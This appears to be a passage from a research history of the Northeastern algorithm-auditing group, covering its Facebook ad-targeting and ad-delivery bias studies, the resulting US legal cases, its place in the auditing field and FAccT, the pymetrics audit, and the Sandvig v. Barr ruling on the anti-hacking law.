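In March 2019, about two weeks before the delivery study appeared, Facebook settled a lawsuit by civil rights groups. It agreed to remove some targeting options for housing, job and credit ads, and to replace lookalike audiences for those ads with "Special Ad Audiences", which ignored age, sex, postcode and some other attributes. Sapieżyński, Mislove and others tested these audiences in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019).

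The researchers gave Facebook a list of 10,000 Black voters and asked it to find similar people. The old lookalike tool returned an audience containing 61% of a much larger set of Black voters in North Carolina, but only 16% of a comparable set of white voters. The Special Ad tool showed a similar but slightly smaller bias. The researchers could check only the part of each audience that lived in North Carolina, and called the evidence for the rest suggestive. Even so, the result is strong evidence that removing race-related inputs does not remove racial bias from the output, because so much else about a person is correlated with race.

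In a 2021 study that cost up to $13,000, Ali, Sapieżyński, Korolova, Mislove and Rieke bought ads with different political messages and compared what it cost to reach different voters. Facebook charged more to reach people it judged unsympathetic to the message, which makes it harder for a campaign to reach its opponents' supporters, especially on a small budget. In 2022 Kaplan, Gerzon, Mislove and Sapieżyński varied the person pictured in ads, using stock photographs and computer-generated faces. Facebook showed pictures of Black people more often to Black users, and pictures of young women disproportionately to older men.

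In all these experiments, the researchers bought the ads themselves. For a 2023 study, Ali, Mislove, Sapieżyński and two colleagues instead collected over 32,000 ads that Facebook had shown to a panel of 132 people over three months. Older people and members of minority groups saw more scams, clickbait and other problematic ads. Some of these ads had no specific targeting, which suggests that Facebook's delivery system was part of the cause.

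Sapieżyński, Kaplan, Mislove and Korolova later studied targeting again, using ads from the 2022 US midterm elections. Facebook had by then removed options that referred directly to politics or ethnicity, but major political advertisers were using seemingly neutral interests that divided people along much the same lines. Speicher and colleagues had described this workaround in 2018.

### Could qualifications explain the skew?

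The 2019 study had not controlled for genuine job qualifications, which US employment law allows advertisers to take into account. Facebook could therefore argue that an ad for lumber jobs should reach more men because more men than women are qualified to cut timber.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) answered this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by advertising pairs of jobs that required similar qualifications at companies that employed different proportions of men and women. Anyone qualified to deliver pizza for Domino's should also be qualified to deliver groceries for Instacart, so if Facebook showed the Domino's ad to more men, qualifications could not be the reason. They ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, with different audiences.

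| Job | Employer or industry with more men | Employer or industry with more women | Facebook runs with skew | LinkedIn runs with skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (cars) | Reeds Jewelers | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, the skew always matched the existing workforce. The single positive result on LinkedIn is weak evidence of skew. It barely reached statistical significance, and with nine tests at the 95% level, there is about a 37% chance of at least one false positive even if no skew exists (1 − 0.95⁹, assuming the tests are independent).

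The finding for Facebook is more certain than the one for LinkedIn. LinkedIn does not report viewers' sex, so Imana and colleagues inferred it from location, which LinkedIn withheld for 31% to 43% of viewers. The LinkedIn ads for sales jobs also had small audiences. The researchers could therefore have missed a modest skew, and they wrote only that they had failed to find one.

Differences in interest are harder to rule out as an explanation than differences in qualifications. Women might be more interested in Instacart, and the researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to act on the ad. When they instead asked for as many viewers as possible, the skew shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three runs for each job. The advertiser's choice of goal therefore explains at most part of the skew.

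Real differences in interest may explain some of the rest, since Facebook's predictions draw on how people have responded to ads before. This doesn't settle whether the practice is fair. A woman who wants a lumber job may never see the ad because other women ignored similar ones, and she has no way of finding out. Interest is also not a qualification, so the legal defence that Imana and colleagues set out to test would not cover it. How far US employment law applies to advertising platforms is still uncertain.

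### The $5 billion settlement

Mislove says the group's work identified behaviour that both US cases against Facebook addressed. This is accurate for the FTC case, but the behaviour was only a small part of that case. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, the largest civil penalty in the FTC's history. The Justice Department (2019) listed the use of two-factor phone numbers for advertising as Count 6 in its court filing. According to the complaint, as quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order*, the practice lasted from November 2015 to March 2018. Venkatadri's team ran their experiments in early 2018.

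Gizmodo's *FTC to Accuse Facebook of Using 2FA Numbers for Ads* (2019) directly connected the FTC's charge about two-factor authentication phone numbers to the study by Northeastern and Princeton researchers. Advocacy groups also used the finding in a complaint to the FTC, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Facebook Complaint to FTC*. The study plausibly prompted the charge, but it did not produce the $5 billion penalty, because much of the case concerned Facebook's violations of a 2012 privacy order, including how it let outside app developers collect the data of users' friends.

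### The housing case against Meta

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed its complaint about Facebook's ads in August 2018 and formally charged the company on 28 March 2019. The group's delivery study appeared on 3 April, so it did not start the housing case. It was timely, though, because Facebook had responded to the charge by claiming that HUD had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated.

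The Justice Department sued Facebook, by then renamed Meta, in June 2022. Its *Complaint* (2022) covered targeting, lookalike audiences and delivery, all of which the group had audited. The group's influence is clearest in the passage on Special Ad Audiences. The department cited tests in which an all-male source list produced an audience that was 99% male with the lookalike tool and still more than 95% male with Special Ad Audiences, which replaced it. It attributed the tests to an academic paper from December 2019 that it did not name, but the date and subject match *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*.

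The complaint also refers to unnamed researchers who found that housing ads picturing a Black family were less likely to reach white users than otherwise identical ads picturing a white family. The delivery experiment published in 2019 was a different experiment, which varied the price and type of housing.

For its main evidence on delivery, the government ran its own audit, placing more than 150 ads for real homes in two neighbouring towns in New York State, one majority Black and one over 90% white. The target audience had equal numbers of Black and white people, similar in income, age and sex. Facebook delivered the ads more than 80,000 times, and steered each town's ads towards users of that town's majority race. The audit used the paid-ad method and added a control for income. The department did not say where it got the design, so influence is likely but unproven.

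The department alleged that Facebook's own employees had acknowledged in 2018 that removing protected traits from the software's inputs would not stop the skew. The group had not yet published either of its studies on the point.

### The remedy, and rulings in Europe

The court approved a settlement on 27 June 2022, according to the Justice Department, so no judge decided whether Meta had broken the law. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York called the lawsuit the department's first case on algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta agreed to drop the Special Ad tool and to change how it delivers housing ads. The 2019 settlement had not addressed ad delivery.

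Meta's new system compares the people who have seen a housing ad with the audience eligible to see it, and adjusts later delivery to bring the two closer. The Justice Department (2023) announced agreement on the system that January, and Law360's *United States Of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reported that supervision would last until 2026. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested the system with real ads in 2025. It reduced the differences in delivery between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget bought a smaller audience.

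European bodies have since ruled on job ads, which the US housing case did not cover. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users, and later that year France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion. Neither finding is binding as a court judgment is. Both cases began with tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which bought job ads without targeting either sex and used Facebook's reports to see who received them. Sapieżyński has testified to the European Parliament, but the direct evidence in both cases came from Global Witness.

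## How far did the group shape algorithm auditing as a field and the FAccT conference?

Mislove, Wilson and Lazer co-wrote about a quarter of the audits in Bandy's 2021 review of the field, and nearly half of those published before 2017. Several other researchers were running similar tests by 2013, so the group did not invent the method. Wilson helped run the FAccT conference from its first year, but the group published most of its best-known audits elsewhere. Mislove and Wilson also challenged a US anti-hacking law in court, and the ruling made some kinds of audit legally safer.

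### The group's share of the early audits

Fifteen of the 62 audits that Bandy reviewed have Mislove, Wilson or Lazer anywhere in the author list, based on the references in Bandy's tables.

| Years | Audits reviewed | With Mislove, Wilson or Lazer | With Mislove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 11 | 5 (45%) | 4 (36%) |
| 2017–2020 | 51 | 10 (20%) | 4 (8%) |
| All years | 62 | 15 (24%) | 8 (13%) |

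Wilson is an author of 12 of the 15 papers, Mislove of eight and Lazer of five. By this measure Wilson contributed more than Mislove, especially after 2016. The count is generous to the group because it gives full credit for joint work. For example, it includes a 2018 study of Facebook's explanations of its ads, led by Athanasios Andreou, with Mislove as the last of six authors.

The 45% figure is based on only 11 papers, and Bandy's list omits three of the group's best-known studies: the 2015 Uber audit, the 2018 study of discriminatory ad targeting and the 2019 study of ad delivery. Bandy began with a database search and found many of the papers from 2015 and earlier by other means. He warned that the search could miss early studies that weren't described as audits. It probably missed papers by other researchers too, so the group's true share could be higher or lower.

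A share of the papers is also a poor measure of influence. Bandy looked for audits among papers that cited any of three works he considered influential in the field. The three, none of which came from Northeastern, were the 2014 methods paper by Sandvig and colleagues and an essay each by Tarleton Gillespie and Rob Kitchin.

### A much larger field

The group's share of published audits would have fallen even if it had kept publishing at the same rate. Urman and colleagues, including Hannák, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms published through 2024. They found fewer than five a year before 2017, more than 20 a year from 2021, and more than 30 in both 2023 and 2024.

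Search, the group's first subject, is still the most studied area, with 78 of the 176 audits. Few recent audits have examined price discrimination, another of the group's early subjects. Researchers now more often ask whether results are accurate or harmful than whether they are personalised.

The Facebook advertising audits are well known, but their method has not spread widely. Only ten of the 176 studies repurposed a platform's own tools, and all ten were about ad delivery. One likely reason is that few other systems let an outsider pay to run an experiment on real users. Some of this work comes from the group's former collaborators, such as Korolova, who followed her audit of job ads with one of education ads.

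Fifteen of the audits have an author at a Swiss institution, which puts Switzerland third after the United States (96) and Germany (32). Hannák's move to Zurich does not account for all of these. Her two co-authors on the review also work in Switzerland, and Aleksandra Urman has published audits without her, including a 2022 study of TikTok.

### Who started algorithm auditing?

Hannák's statement that she created the method does not fit the order of events. The earliest audit in Bandy's review is a 2012 paper by Jakub Mikians and colleagues, who used sock puppets to look for differences in online prices. Prices varied with a customer's location and whether the customer appeared affluent or careful with money. The Northeastern study of Google Search came out the following year.

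Two other audits from 2013 came from researchers studying racial discrimination, while the Northeastern group was measuring personalisation. Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 names and found that ads suggesting an arrest record tended to appear beside names associated with Black people. Safiya Noble searched Google for "black girls" and found that five of the top ten results were sexualised or pornographic.

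In their 2014 methods paper, Sandvig and colleagues took the word "audit" from tests that government economists had designed to detect racial discrimination in housing. In 2015 Amit Datta and colleagues used sock puppets to test Google's ads and found that simulated men were more likely than simulated women to see ads for high-paying jobs. Visiting web pages about substance abuse also changed the ads, but Google did not reveal this on its settings page, which was supposed to show users what it had inferred about them.

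Hannák and the group carried out the earliest audit of search personalisation in Bandy's review. They also carefully used duplicate accounts to measure noise. This made later audits more reliable, but it was an improvement to a method that others were already using.

Researchers who had started separately soon began to work together. In 2016 Sandvig and his colleague Karrie Karahalios co-wrote the study of disputed borders on online maps with Wilson and Soeller. In 2021 Sandvig and Karahalios joined Wilson, Robertson, Danaë Metaxa and two others in publishing *Auditing Algorithms: Understanding Algorithmic Systems from the Outside In*, a 73-page monograph on how to audit. The monograph is the group's most direct contribution to teaching the method, although it was a joint work and Mislove was not involved.

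Mislove himself contributed less to teaching. He and Wilson wrote a 2018 handbook chapter on collecting web data ethically. Robertson and Wilson also published software for auditing search engines, so other researchers don't have to build their own.

### The FAccT conference

Wilson's CV lists him as co-chair of the programme committee for the first conference, in 2018, which gave him a direct say in which papers were accepted. He also served on its executive committee from 2017 to 2021 and its steering committee from 2021 to 2024, and in 2022 he chaired its track on evaluating data and algorithms.

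Mislove had a briefer role. According to his CV, he was on the steering committee in 2018, was publications chair in 2019 and served on the programme committee for three years. He had chaired a workshop on data and algorithmic transparency in 2016, with Wilson on its programme committee.

As authors, the two were less prominent. Their CVs list five FAccT papers from 2018 to 2025, though Mislove's list stops in early 2022.

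| Year | Subject | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Discriminatory ad targeting on Facebook | Mislove |
| 2019 | Experiments that websites run on their visitors | Wilson |
| 2021 | Hiring software made by pymetrics | Both |
| 2022 | Altered images that defeat fair image search | Wilson |
| 2025 | Accent bias in AI voice services | Wilson |

The group's major audits mostly appeared at conferences older than FAccT. It published its Google and Amazon studies at the World Wide Web Conference (WWW), its retail and Uber studies at the Internet Measurement Conference (IMC), and its TaskRabbit study at CSCW, a conference on cooperative work. These all came out before FAccT existed, but even after it began, the group published its 2019 studies of ad delivery, phone numbers and data brokers at other venues.

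*Gender Shades*, the audit from the first conference that most clearly influenced later audits, came from outside the group. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis software and found that one product had an error rate of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. Bandy called the study seminal and traced many later audits of computer vision to it. The group's influence on FAccT therefore came mainly through Wilson's work as an organiser.

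### The pymetrics audit

The 2021 FAccT paper differed from the group's other audits because the company being audited, Pymetrics, invited and paid the auditors. Pymetrics was a start-up that used machine learning to recommend job candidates to employers, based on how the candidates played a set of short computer games. It said it removed bias from each model before an employer used it.

The company's test came from the "four-fifths rule" in US hiring guidelines, which is also the source of the 0.8 threshold in the 2018 Facebook study. Pymetrics divided the lowest group pass rate by the highest. If a model recommended 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio would be 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84, and the model would pass. If it recommended only 38% of women, the ratio would be 0.76, which is below 0.8, and Pymetrics would retrain the model and test it again until it passed.

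The researchers examined the source code in the summer of 2020. According to Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, they mainly wanted to know whether the code applied the four-fifths rule as the company's documents described. They concluded that it did. Access to the code, which the group had not had in its outside audits of Google and Facebook, let the researchers check the company's procedure directly instead of inferring it from results.

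Pymetrics paid for the audit with a $104,000 grant to Wilson and Mislove. Its staff, including co-founder Frida Polli, also co-authored the paper *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) with Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues. Northeastern University's report nevertheless described the audit as independent.

The objection is that a company that pays for an audit can choose the question and reject any auditor likely to embarrass it. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring software and the incentives behind them. It concluded that audits alone would not make companies accountable, and called for specific standards enforced by regulators.

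Wilson and colleagues argued that an audit's independence depends on how the parties set it up, and recommended ways to keep audits independent while still giving companies a reason to take part. Their reply is reasonable, since outsiders cannot inspect private code without the owner's consent. It does not fully answer the objection, because other researchers cannot repeat the inspection unless pymetrics lets them.

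The audit's narrow question is a bigger problem than the payment. The researchers tested whether pymetrics followed its own interpretation of the hiring guidelines. Software could pass that test and still choose people for reasons unrelated to the job, or treat disabled candidates unfairly. The audit is good evidence that pymetrics did what it said, but weak evidence that its software was fair in any broader sense.

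### The lawsuit over the anti-hacking law

Most auditors work without permission, which created a legal risk in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Many websites ban fake accounts in their terms of service, so a sock puppet audit, which uses such accounts, could be a crime if breaking those terms counted as unauthorized access.

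In June 2016 Mislove, Wilson, Sandvig, Karahalios and a non-profit journalism group, First Look Media Works, sued the US government, with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union. Mislove and Wilson wanted to create fictitious job seekers and jobs on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster to see whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. They planned to label each profile and job advert as fictitious. Mislove testified that he was very worried about the risk of exposing his students to prosecution.

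The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2018) dismissed most of the case but let Mislove and Wilson pursue one claim, that prosecuting them for this research would violate their right to free speech. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr*, the judge found that the law prohibited the fictitious accounts but not most of what the researchers wanted to do.

The government argued that the researchers had no concrete plans and faced no real threat. Its guidance cautioned prosecutors against bringing such cases. The judge disagreed because the researchers already had funding and ethics approval, and the Justice Department had never ruled out prosecution. A senior department official had testified that a prosecution on similar facts was not "impossible".

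On 27 March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia changed his reading of the CFAA and held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under it. He dismissed the case as moot because the law did not prohibit the planned research, and he expressly avoided the constitutional question. The final ruling therefore does not support Mislove's description of the case as a successful constitutional challenge.

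The judge compared the crime to breaking and entering. A person commits it by getting past a real barrier, such as a password check, and a page of terms is not such a barrier. He gave several reasons:

- Terms of service are long, often change and are seldom read, so they give people too little warning that they might be committing a crime.
- Letting companies define crimes in their terms would turn each website into "its own criminal jurisdiction".
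- Courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour.
- A broader reading might violate the right to free speech, and courts prefer to avoid that problem where they can.

The last reason means the constitutional argument did affect the result, though the judge never decided whether it was correct. Techdirt's *DC Court Says Terms Of Service Violations Can't Trigger Federal CFAA Prosecutions* (2020) quoted a further holding that the researchers' plans would not "exceed" authorised access either. According to *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), on Eric Goldman's blog, the researchers had effectively won.

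The ACLU of D.C. called the ruling a victory but "just one judge's opinion", and other courts did not have to follow it. The judge noted that breaking terms of service could still have consequences under civil law. He left open whether researchers would be committing a crime if they continued after a company sent a letter demanding that they stop.

The ACLU soon cited the ruling throughout a brief in *Van Buren v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about a police officer who misused a database. In June 2021 the Court also read the CFAA narrowly. That decision did more than the researchers' own case to reduce the legal risk for auditors across the country, though it is unclear how much the brief influenced it.

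### American platforms, English and simple categories

The group's work shares some weaknesses with the field it helped to build. Urman, Hannák and colleagues found that 100 of the 176 audits used data from the United States, more than four times as many as for any other country. Three-quarters examined content in English, and 32 of the 38 studies that considered gender treated it as binary. These criticisms apply to much of Hannák's own earlier work.

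Most of the group's main audits covered American companies and users. Some also used narrow categories. Urman and colleagues list the 2018 study of résumé searches as one of 12 that examined only gender. The TaskRabbit study classified workers' race as white, Black or Asian.

Three studies are exceptions. The map study compared what Google showed in many countries, and was one of only three audits in the review to include India. The TaskRabbit study considered race and gender together, and is the earliest of three audits that Bandy classed as examining combined identities. A 2024 study of image search by Wilson, Ghosh and others included a non-binary category and measured skin tone on a graded scale.

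Urman and colleagues argue that access cannot explain the narrow focus, because people almost anywhere can use these platforms. This argument is strong for search engines, which the group could have tested in other languages, but weaker for the Facebook audits of race, which depended on North Carolina's public voter records. The same design would not work in a country without such records. Researchers can also learn little from it about groups too small or too spread out to form a separate audience.
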